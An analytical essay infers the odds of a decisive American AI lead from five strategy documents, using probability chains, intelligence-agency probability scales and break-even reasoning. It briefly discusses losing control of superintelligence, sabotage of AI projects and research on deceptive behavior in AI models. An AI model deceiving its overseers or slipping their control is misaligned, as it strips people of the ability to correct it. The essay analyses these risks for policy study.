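# Odds of a decisive American lead implied by national AGI project and deterrence proposals

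## What a decisive lead is and how a document can imply its odds

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence is one large enough to let the state that holds it dominate all its rivals, militarily and politically. Five influential documents published between June 2024 and May 2026 advise the United States to race for a commanding position in AI, to protect the lead it already had, or to give up the idea of dominance altogether. None attaches a percentage to its recommendations, but the recommendations depend on odds. For example, a crash program to beat China makes sense to somebody who thinks it has a fair chance of working, but looks reckless to somebody who expects it to end in sabotage or an accident. A reader can therefore infer the range of probabilities under which a document's wording and advice both make sense. That range is the document's implied odds, and because it is always the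 reader's inference, nobody should quote it as the author's forecast.

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged an American-led alliance of democracies to keep a lead of about two years, with far tighter security at the AI companies and eventually a government project. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gains an advantage in AI, even a temporary one, and shares the benefits with countries that join. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs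 the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, instead advises states against any bid for dominance because rivals would sabotage it. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) presents two scenarios and calls for tighter chip export controls, more exports of American AI and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

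### Being first and being dominant

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all of them. Writers do not always distinguish the two. The Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. The difference matters for odds because arguments about military dominance mostly concern superintelligence, while a forecast about AGI may concern a much earlier system.

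The usual route from one to the other is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research produce rapid AI progress. Hendrycks and colleagues call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion", which becomes an explosion only if the improvements come fast enough and do not soon level off. In their example, an AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and its owners make 10,000 copies of it. Even if this workforce speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development fits into a year.

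A lead is the time, in months or years, by which one side's best AI is ahead of the other's. Calendar time is an awkward unit because the amount of progress in a month depends on how fast AI is advancing. If progress runs at ten times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress. Two people can therefore agree that the United States is six months ahead but disagree about whether that lead is decisive, if only one of them expects an intelligence explosion.

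A country can develop a technology first without becoming dominant. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but its monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two grades of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" has also overturned the nuclear balance and controls its rivals' fate. A state is at least as likely to reach the lower grade as the higher one, so a reader has to settle which one an author means before attaching a number. Some authors mean neither. Anthropic, for example, objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. A lead of a year or two in such a contest could be very valuable without settling it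 permanently.

### What has to go right

Suppose that somebody does build superintelligence. The chance that the United States comes out of it with a decisive lead is then a product of four factors:

P(decisive lead) = P(US first) × P(lead long enough) × P(lead used before theft or sabotage cancels it) × P(control of the AI kept)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. P(US first) is the chance that an American project gets there before any other. P(lead long enough) is the chance that the nearest rival is then far enough behind for the Americans to turn software into power, which takes time because they still have to design, build and field the weapons.

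The next factor is what rivals do in the meantime. They may steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI, and run their own copy, or they may wreck the project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating attacks, from insiders bribed or extorted into tampering with training data, to cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply, to missiles. The last factor, control, is the chance that the AI still does what its owners want throughout.

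The invented probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 multiply to about 16%. So a person can be nearly sure that America will be first and still think a decisive American lead is unlikely.

Multiplying the factors also shows which improvements matter most. Making American priority certain, rather than 90% likely, raises the result only from 16% to 17.5%. Protecting the project better, so that the chance of using the lead in time rises from 0.5 to 0.8, raises it to 25%. For the product of four equal factors to exceed one half, each must exceed 84%.

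Chains of this kind can fairly be criticized because anybody can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. The criticism applies when people estimate each factor without assuming that the earlier steps happened. Suppose that American labs are as likely to have tight security as loose security. With tight security, the lead has an 80% chance of being long enough and, independently, an 80% chance of surviving theft and sabotage. With loose security, both chances are 20%. Each chance averages 50%, which gives the two middle factors of the example. But a long enough lead is itself evidence of tight security, so once we know the lead was long enough, its chance of surviving is 68%. With 0.68 as the third factor, the chain gives 21%. Failing to make each factor conditional on the ones before it will usually make the estimate too low.

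The other 84% in the original example covers outcomes in which China gets there first, the American lead is too short to use, both powers end up running the same stolen model, or nobody controls the AI. A low chance of American dominance therefore does not imply a high chance of Chinese dominance. The chain also assumes that someone builds superintelligence. If there is only an even chance of that in the period in question, 16% becomes 8%.

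### Probability words

The most direct way to get odds out of a text without numbers is to translate its probability words. American intelligence agencies have an official dictionary for the purpose. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that usually goes by its number, ICD 203, analysts must take their terms from one of two parallel sets:

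| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI also forbids analysts from combining a degree of likelihood and a level of confidence in one sentence. "Likely" describes an event, while "high confidence" describes the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Readers tend to confuse the two when they appear together.

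Efforts to define such words precisely go back to Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national intelligence estimates in the 1950s and 1960s. In his CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. He thought the analysts' duty was to decide how likely the attack was and then find language that conveyed "our exact judgment". Kent asked about two dozen NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports to turn probability words into numbers. They agreed on some of the words but gave widely different numbers for others, according to *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018).

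Publishing an official scale for such phrases does not solve this problem. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 volunteers eight sentences from real American intelligence reports, two each for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each sentence, the volunteers wrote down the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. The researchers then compared each volunteer's range with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the scale defines it as 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they span together, an overlap of 53%.

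When readers saw only the probability words, their interpretations overlapped with the official ranges by 32% on average. The average was 66% for readers who saw the official range in brackets right after the word. A link to the table of ranges or a mouse-over pop-up helped much less. Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely".

The 32% somewhat overstates the confusion. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–65% is within the official range but scores only 20%, because the measure gives lower scores to ranges narrower than the official one. The volunteers were also members of the public, more than half of them Australian, rather than officials who read such reports for work. Still, even with the numbers printed in front of them, their answers overlapped with the intended range by only two-thirds.

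Vaguer phrases convey odds less reliably. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Adam Kucharski reports on more than 150,000 judgments from over 5,000 people who took his online quiz. Their estimates varied most for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40–50% chance. When asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability, people split almost evenly. The participants chose to take a quiz on probability words, so they aren't a representative sample, though they are probably more careful with these words than most people.

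None of the five documents falls under ICD 203, and their wording fits its scale poorly. Anthropic writes that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible to lock in", but the ICD 203 table has no row for "may". Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely" if people start a full-throttle intelligence recursion. That is closer to the table's "very likely" and "highly probable", which both mean 80–95%, but those percentages are ODNI's, and Hendrycks and colleagues never adopted them.

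Probability words are also hard to interpret because they imply recommendations. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found in one experiment that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A speaker with 30% in mind can encourage a listener to act by saying "there is a chance" or discourage them by saying "it is doubtful". In a document written to persuade policymakers, the author probably chose some of the probability words for this effect, which makes them rather weak evidence of what the author believes.

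### Conditions: status quo odds and policy odds

A text can also imply odds through its ifs. Anthropic ties the 12-to-24-month lead to a condition: the United States and its allies must act now against export-control evasion and distillation. In the company's other scenario policymakers leave the gaps open or widen them, and Chinese models trail by only a few months in 2028. There are two probabilities in a passage like this. Status quo odds are the chance of a decisive lead if the government ignores the document's advice. Policy odds are the chance if it follows the advice. (Anthropic's own scenarios concern a large lead, which may or may not be decisive, but the same split applies.)

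Neither of these is a forecast. To get one, a reader needs a further number, the chance that the government really does follow the advice. Say that the policy odds are 50%, the status quo odds 10%, and the chance of adoption 40%:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

Somebody who remembers only the hopeful scenario will think the odds are 50%, almost twice the forecast. Long lists of conditions make this error worse. If success needs three policies, and each has an independent 70% chance of passing and working, the chance that all three do is about a third.

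The case for a policy depends more on how much it raises the odds of a decisive lead than on how high those odds are. If a decisive lead is worth 100 units and the policy's downsides amount to 5, the policy is worthwhile if it raises the odds by more than five percentage points. An increase from 4% to 10% is enough, and so is one from 80% to 86%. A reader can therefore infer little from an urgent tone about whether the author expects success, since the author may think the lead is nearly safe but worth a little extra protection, or may think it is nearly lost.

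Following advice can also lower the odds it was meant to raise. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke hostile countermeasures from China, which would reduce the third factor in the chain. On their view, the policy odds of such a project are worse than its supporters assume, because the supporters don't expect China to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead, which they consider successful when nobody gets a strategic monopoly, so the odds of a decisive American lead should be low if governments followed their advice.

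### Advice and the break-even rule

What an author recommends is often better evidence of belief than how the author hedges. Let W be the value of winning, L the value of a rival's victory, C the value of a catastrophe such as losing control of the AI or a great-power war, and R the value of the best alternative to racing, whether that is a treaty, a deterrence standoff or ordinary competition. Racing beats the alternative when

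p(win)·W + p(rival wins)·L + p(catastrophe)·C > R

Break-even odds are the lowest p(win) that satisfies the rule. Here p(win) is a policy probability, the chance of a decisive lead if the country races.

In the simplest case, W is 100, L is 0, and catastrophe is left out. An adviser who values the alternative at 60 should recommend racing only if the chance of winning is above 60%. An adviser who values it at 10 needs a chance just above 10%, and so could recommend racing while expecting it to fail almost nine times in ten. A low opinion of the alternative can therefore justify racing without confidence in winning. Readers can easily miss this, because urgency about the alternative ("China will do it if we don't") sounds like optimism about the outcome.

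If the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, with C at −100 and R still at 10, the catastrophe term subtracts 20. Winning then has to contribute 30, so the required chance of winning rises from 10% to 30%. Each additional percentage point of risk raises the required chance by one point. It also lowers the greatest possible chance of winning, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. At a 45% chance of catastrophe, the required and greatest possible chances of winning are both 55%. Above that level of risk, no possible chance of beating China justifies the race on these values.

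Different values permit far more risk. Suppose that not racing means falling behind for good, and that this and losing the race are each worth −50. Every outcome is then a win, a loss or a catastrophe, and racing is worthwhile only if p(win) is more than a third of p(catastrophe). A 7% chance of winning would justify a 20% chance of catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this kind of reasoning. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable.

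The rule leaves out one common result, a race that nobody wins. The worked cases with L at 0 treat a stalemate as worth nothing, which may be too harsh. If a failed race left the country no worse off than the alternative would have, any chance of winning would justify the attempt. Much of the dispute between those who want a race and those who want deterrence is therefore about how much harm a failed race would do, and someone who expects little harm can support racing at very low odds.

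A recommendation gives only a bound on the odds, not a point estimate. If an author recommends racing, values the alternative at 10 and accepts a 20% chance of catastrophe, a reader can infer that the author puts the chance of winning above 30%. The author would give the same advice at 31% or 75%. Advice against racing gives a ceiling in the same way. Authors seldom state their values for W, L, C and R, so the reader has to supply them. If two readers of the same page both ignore catastrophe, one who sets R at 60 will infer a chance above 60%, while one who sets R at 10 will infer only a chance above 10%.

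The inference also assumes that the advice follows from the author's beliefs about the outcome, but advocates can have other reasons. Anthropic, for example, sells AI models, and the export controls it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. Its analysis may still be right, but it might make much the same recommendation across a wider range of private beliefs than the arithmetic suggests. ODNI forbids intelligence analysts from shaping their judgments to advocate a policy.

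The three kinds of evidence are more useful together. Suppose an author recommends racing but also writes that success is "not likely". On the ICD 203 scale "likely" begins at 55%, so the wording implies odds below about 55%. With R at 10 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, the recommendation implies odds of at least 30%. The implied odds are therefore between 30% and about 55%. If success also depends on a policy that the government may never adopt, that range describes only the odds under the policy, and the forecast is lower unless the status quo odds are just as good.

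## Situational Awareness: a two-year lead and a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. His argument about an American lead starts from that date. Once AI systems can do AI research, he expects an intelligence explosion, then decades of weapons progress within a few years, and then complete dominance for whoever is ahead. He gives a year, a lead length or an amount of computing power for nearly every step, but almost never a probability.

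### From automated research to superintelligence

The 2027 date comes from extending trends. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that algorithms were becoming more efficient about as fast. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools. Between 2019 and 2023, these trends took OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of that size by 2027.

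*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates how many automated researchers the companies could then run. It assumes tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 price, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour. The chips could therefore do the thinking of nearly 200 million people, or about 100 million if half the chips were used for experiments.

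That is hundreds of thousands of times the research staff of a leading lab. Aschenbrenner expects a much smaller speedup in progress, because the automated researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than human researchers do. He assumes a tenfold speedup, which fits a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He also allows that the last parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which could delay the explosion by a couple of years. He mainly expects the step from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman AI to take a year, or at most a few.

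A tenfold speedup is at the high end of a later estimate by Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher whose work Aschenbrenner cites as support. In March 2025, Davidson thought that three years of AI progress in one year was most likely and that ten was possible, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. At three times the usual pace, a two-month lead is worth six months of ordinary progress, compared with 20 months at ten times the pace.

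In Aschenbrenner's scenario, superintelligence then does research in every other field, including robotics and weapons. He expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade. He thinks the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

### The Gulf War and the nuclear deterrent

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such an advantage would mean in battle. As he tells it in *Situational Awareness*, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers. But the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors and tank sights. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He writes that a lead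 of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could bring an equally decisive advantage.

The comparison depends on how many years of military progress each year of AI lead provides. A century of progress in just under a decade is a little over ten years of progress per calendar year, so a lead of two to three years would produce the 20-to-30-year technology gap that separated the coalition from Iraq. A one-year lead would produce a gap of only about ten years. If superintelligence only tripled the pace of military progress, the leader would need to be seven to ten years ahead to have the same advantage. The analogy therefore works only if Aschenbrenner is right about the speed of weapons development, and the Gulf War is not evidence for that.

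The coalition had also spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A state with a two-year lead in AI would have designs before it had weapons. Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories to close that gap, and he concedes that nobody knows how much friction will slow them down. He replies that a decisive advantage does not require anything close to godlike technology.

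Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner needs a separate argument for a rival like China. He thinks it "seems likely" that superintelligence would allow its owner to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. On the ICD 203 scale, "likely" would mean 55–80%. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sneak in and sabotage the weapons, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a strategic monopoly, the higher of their two grades of dominance. The drones and interceptors require production on an enormous scale, so they fit a lead of years much better than one of months.

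### How long a lead he wants

A lead can be long enough to win a war and still too short to develop superintelligence safely. Aschenbrenner cares about both, and he names several lengths of time:

| Length | What he expects |
|---|---|
| 1–2 months | A breakneck arms race with no margin for safety, and at best a pyrrhic victory |
| "Mere months" | Plausibly a decisive military advantage, if the intelligence explosion is fast |
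| 6 months (a delay, not a lead) | Extra safety work in the middle of the intelligence explosion |
| 1–2 years | A reasonable margin for safety |
| 1–3 years | Possibly an advantage like the coalition's over Iraq |
| About 2 years | A "healthy lead", with complete military dominance and time to stabilize the world |

The six-month delay shortens the American lead by six months. A 24-month lead would shrink to 18 months, and a two-month lead would leave the United States four months behind. This holds however fast AI is advancing, provided that China follows the same path at the same pace. Aschenbrenner worries that China would go faster, because it might be less cautious.

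The lead he needs is therefore the length of the pause plus whatever margin is decisive. With a six-month pause, a nine-month lead is enough if three months are decisive. If it takes the two years that match the lower end of the Gulf War gap, he needs two and a half years, which is more than his healthy lead. A two-year lead would give him both safety and dominance only if a lead of about 18 months is decisive. He never does this calculation, and he describes the healthy lead as a buffer for safety more often than as a margin of victory.

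His case that a lead of only months could be decisive is more tentative. It requires a rapid intelligence explosion, followed by superhuman hacking that shuts down enemy militaries, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, or new bioweapons. He introduces these possibilities with "plausible" and "perhaps", but they still affect the odds because they give the United States some chance of dominance even if China almost catches up.

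### Where the lead comes from and how it could disappear

Aschenbrenner expects Western labs to be well ahead by default, since they have much of the talent and have made all the recent breakthroughs. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he says American labs are "years ahead" and thinks their secrets could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. On his trends, computing power and algorithms together improve about tenfold a year, so an advantage of 10x to 100x is worth one to two years, close to his healthy lead.

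Nearly all of that advantage is knowledge, which China could steal. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets and that the labs did almost no background checks. Some people object that stolen secrets are useless without practical experience of training large models, but he answers that Chinese labs already have that experience and that somebody could explain the missing recipe in a one-hour call.

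Without the secrets, the American lead would depend on better hardware. Situational Awareness estimates that China's best AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. At tenfold progress a year, that would set China back only four to six months, and less in practice, because chips are only part of the cost of a datacenter. The paper also suggests that China could build more than the Americans. It expects electricity to be the main constraint on the largest clusters, which might need 100 gigawatts each, and in the previous decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

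Theft of the weights would be worse. If China copied an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion, it could start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thinks that even after a crash security program by the companies, China would probably get the weights if it made them its top priority. The expert thinks reducing the probability to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". This expert's estimate is the closest Aschenbrenner comes to giving a number for any step in the chain.

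### The Project, as a prediction and as advice

He therefore advises the labs to first protect their secrets as well as quantitative trading firms do, and later to move to datacenters with no outside connections, where vetted staff work in secure rooms. He accepts that security slows research, but prefers an American lead that grows at 90% of full speed to one that China steals. He also wants the companies to build their clusters in the United States or in close democratic allies, because a Gulf monarchy that hosted a cluster could use its physical access to steal the weights, or seize the whole site.

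In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. The labs could work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than being nationalized.

Situational Awareness also proposes a coalition of democracies modeled on the Quebec Agreement. In that secret pact, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. A wider group of countries would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for giving up their own projects. China would get a similar offer once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not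 to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on proliferation and safety rules.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim about the project is "not normative, but descriptive". He compares Washington's attitude to AI with its attitude to Covid in February 2020, a few weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions. Predicting that the project will happen makes his advice much easier to accept. If the project is inevitable, the only open questions are when it starts, who joins and how competent it is, and an early start gives officials more time to prepare. A reader who doubts this has to ask whether the country should have such a project at all.

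*Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the distinction between predicting and advising. It argues that his account is performative, meaning that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. That is possible, but nobody has measured how much his essay series changed policy. The claim of inevitability can also lead readers to mistake the policy odds for the forecast.

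The advice also depends on when AGI arrives. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argues that if AGI were ten years further off, there would be time for safety research and diplomacy, and desperate measures would be unnecessary. Kannegieter's reasons for expecting a delay look weaker now. He wrote that language models cannot reason, but the best score on a test of PhD-level science questions rose from 60% to 94% between 2024 and May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026). His conditional argument still holds, because a crash program is much harder to justify when there is time for a slower approach.

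On Aschenbrenner's own timetable, the government project would start after the labs had leaked the key breakthroughs to China. In June 2024 he expected those leaks within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. But he expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, and predicted that the government would be "incredibly late and hamfisted". The project could still protect the weights and any later discoveries, but that is much less than he wanted.

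### The odds his words imply

Aschenbrenner's recommendation to race is weak evidence of how likely he thought success was. He calls an international safety treaty fanciful and believes that losing to China could end freedom and democracy for a century or more. These views make R, the value of the alternative in the break-even rule, very low, so he could sensibly advise racing even at poor odds. His wording is better evidence, but the numbers that follow are a reader's inferences.

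With security as it was in 2024, the odds of a decisive American lead are low. Aschenbrenner writes that on the current course "we will completely surrender this advantage" and that he expects China to match American capabilities. If that means China has an 80–95% chance of catching up, the United States keeps a lead of years in 5–20% of cases. Suppose 70% of those cases end in a decisive American lead. If China does catch up, a decisive lead would still require that the United States finish slightly ahead (say a one in two chance), that a lead of months be decisive (one in four), and that the Americans keep control of an AI they developed at breakneck speed (one in two). All three happen in about 6% of the cases where China catches up, which brings the total odds to between 9% and 19%.

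The policy odds are much higher. With good security, Aschenbrenner expects the Americans to be years ahead, and he thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance. The expert puts the risk of theft in single digits, which leaves a better than 90% chance of keeping the weights. Dubach quotes Aschenbrenner as "incredibly bullish" about solving the technical problem of aligning superintelligence, although Aschenbrenner also warns that things could easily go off the rails. The product of the four factors in the chain is 41% if each is 80%, and 66% if each is 90%.

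Situational Awareness seems to imply that the odds of a decisive American lead are about 10–20% without its proposed policies and 40–65% with them. If there is an even chance that the government acts in time, the midpoints of these ranges give overall odds of about one in three. That fits the remark at the start of the series that we will be in an all-out race with China if we are lucky, and an all-out war if we are not.

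The 90% control factor may be too high. Dubach argues that later research on deceptive behavior in AI models has undermined Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment. Lowering the factor to 60% and leaving the others at 90% reduces the policy odds from 66% to 44%. Aschenbrenner himself is "not confident" that a government project would handle such problems competently, though he is confident that startups would do worse.

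Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Kannegieter points out that he was raising an investment fund based on the series' thesis when it came out. Such a fund profits if investors come to believe that AI will advance quickly and need vast amounts of hardware and power. Its returns depend less obviously on whether America beats China. The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to discount his timeline than to discount his view of the odds once AGI arrives.

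### Whether a long lead invites an attack

Aschenbrenner rejects arms control for superintelligence. He argues in a footnote that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable because the United States and the Soviet Union both kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a state that secretly restarts its program could overpower everyone else before they can respond, so no government can rely on the treaty. He adds in another footnote that there will be a limited period before the leader can no longer be caught, during which the states behind will have "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters".

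Both arguments count against his plan. A rival would want to disable an American project that is plainly two years ahead, and nobody can hide a cluster that uses 100 gigawatts. The lead protects the Americans once they have turned it into defenses, but until then it mainly gives China a reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues base their deterrence proposal on this incentive.

Aschenbrenner would defend the datacenters against sabotage and outright attack and, according to Dubach, threaten nuclear retaliation. He would also offer China the deal, partly to head off a last-ditch strike. He expects that Chinese leaders who know they cannot win will see a settlement as their only option.

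That offer is hard to time. China may refuse an early offer because it still hopes to catch up, by theft if necessary, and it may attack before a late one arrives. China also has to know that it is losing, but the security Aschenbrenner recommends would hide the size of the American lead. The Americans could reveal their lead by demonstrating their AI, but that would also warn China that it has little time left to strike.

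China would also have to believe a promise of noninterference from a country that Aschenbrenner expects will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. He considers a treaty between equals unstable because either side could break out of it. After an American victory, China could no longer do so, but nothing would stop the United States from breaking its promise. The closest his plan comes to a safeguard is the coalition of allies, which he expects to act as a check on how the United States uses superintelligence, but China might not find it very reassuring that the United States would need agreement from allies such as Britain and Japan.

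The plan could still work. Chinese leaders may prefer an unenforceable promise to a war against a nuclear power, and an attack that sets the project back by three months would not erase a two-year lead. But on Aschenbrenner's own premises, it is hard to put the third factor, the chance of using the lead before theft or sabotage erases it, as high as 90%. If it is 50% and the other three factors stay at 90%, the policy odds fall from 66% to 36%. The odds stay at 66% only if the period of vulnerability is very short or the Chinese government does not notice it in time.

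### What had happened by 2026

Dubach checked the predictions against events up to May 2026 and found that the technology and infrastructure forecasts had mostly held up. For example, Aschenbrenner had expected electricity to limit the American buildout, and it did. Most of the political forecasts had not come true so far, or the opposite had happened, though several have until 2028 or later.

On the government project, Dubach found no merger of the labs, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science, and described it in the language of the Manhattan Project. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. Dubach counts these as a partial success for the prediction, but he also measures Aschenbrenner against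 full nationalization, a stricter test than the text supports. Defense contracting is one of the forms Aschenbrenner said the project might take, but there is still no single merged effort under government direction.

Policy on chips went the other way. The administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export limits, in May 2025. In December it announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 it replaced a presumption that it would deny licenses for such chips with case-by-case review. It also authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and construction began on a campus in the Emirates with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. (Dubach's account is a personal blog post, so these figures are only as good as his research.)

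In *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the UAE Embassy says the chips are closely monitored through a pilot system in which the Emirati company G42 gives American partners a real-time view of the chips and of who is using them. The embassy is not a neutral source. Even if the system works as described, it can reveal misuse of the chips but cannot stop a government from seizing the building that houses them, which is Aschenbrenner's worry.

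Security at the labs also seems to have fallen short of what Aschenbrenner wanted. In *Security*, an undated talk that the research organization FAR.AI published, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said its goal was to give American labs the option of "security level 5" within three years. That is roughly the level Aschenbrenner considered necessary to have even a chance against the most capable states.

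The prediction that the labs would leak their breakthroughs by June 2026 is the hardest to judge. Dubach concludes that Aschenbrenner was right that American advances would spread to China but wrong about how. He argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced them from published papers and by reverse engineering, on a fraction of the American labs' budgets. Dubach is a little unfair to say that Aschenbrenner predicted a theft of weights, because Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets were the more likely route. Successful espionage also tends to stay secret, so a lack of public proof is weak evidence that none took place. Still, DeepSeek's progress shows that China had ways to narrow the gap without theft. Distillation, which Anthropic complains about, is another.

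If Dubach is right, the policy odds fall more than the status quo odds, which were already low. Aschenbrenner's lead of one to two years consists mostly of secrets, and a locked-down lab can prevent theft but can't stop competitors from discovering the same things independently. If competitors discover enough to reduce a hundredfold advantage to a tenfold one, Aschenbrenner's own trends imply that the lead shrinks from two years to one. The safety pause uses up half of that, and the remaining six months would be decisive only in his fastest version of the intelligence explosion.

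## The entente strategy: a temporary advantage for democracies

Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to win a war if necessary. Amodei asks for less in the few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace* that set out the entente strategy. He wants democracies to gain a clear but possibly brief advantage in AI and use it to persuade everyone else to stop competing. Whether this works depends on how rivals respond to the offer, which is harder to estimate than the length of a lead.

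### What the coalition would do

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In October 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use its AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it, which is the carrot. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower administration's program to share civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they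 would do better to accept too, because they would get the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

Amodei never claims that the coalition could destroy a rival's nuclear forces, so the military part of his plan seems to need only what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, not the complete dominance Aschenbrenner describes.

Amodei also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by default, because it can greatly improve propaganda and surveillance. He calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", so he, like Aschenbrenner, might recommend his strategy even if he thought it was unlikely to succeed.

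### The RAND paper

Amodei took the name "entente strategy" from the title of a forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND, which he says in a footnote lays out roughly the same plan. Two years later, RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. It may have changed the title, kept the paper private or dropped it. The footnote is not evidence that RAND analyzed the strategy and found that it would work.

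RAND's researchers have since published other advice. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) rejects a sprint to AGI and recommends a "diffusion marathon" to spread AI through the country's economy and institutions. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six archetypal strategies and look for first steps that the country would not regret under any of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, and write that their proposal is not a strategy for winning the race. These papers don't refute the entente strategy, but they mean that RAND's name adds little support to it.

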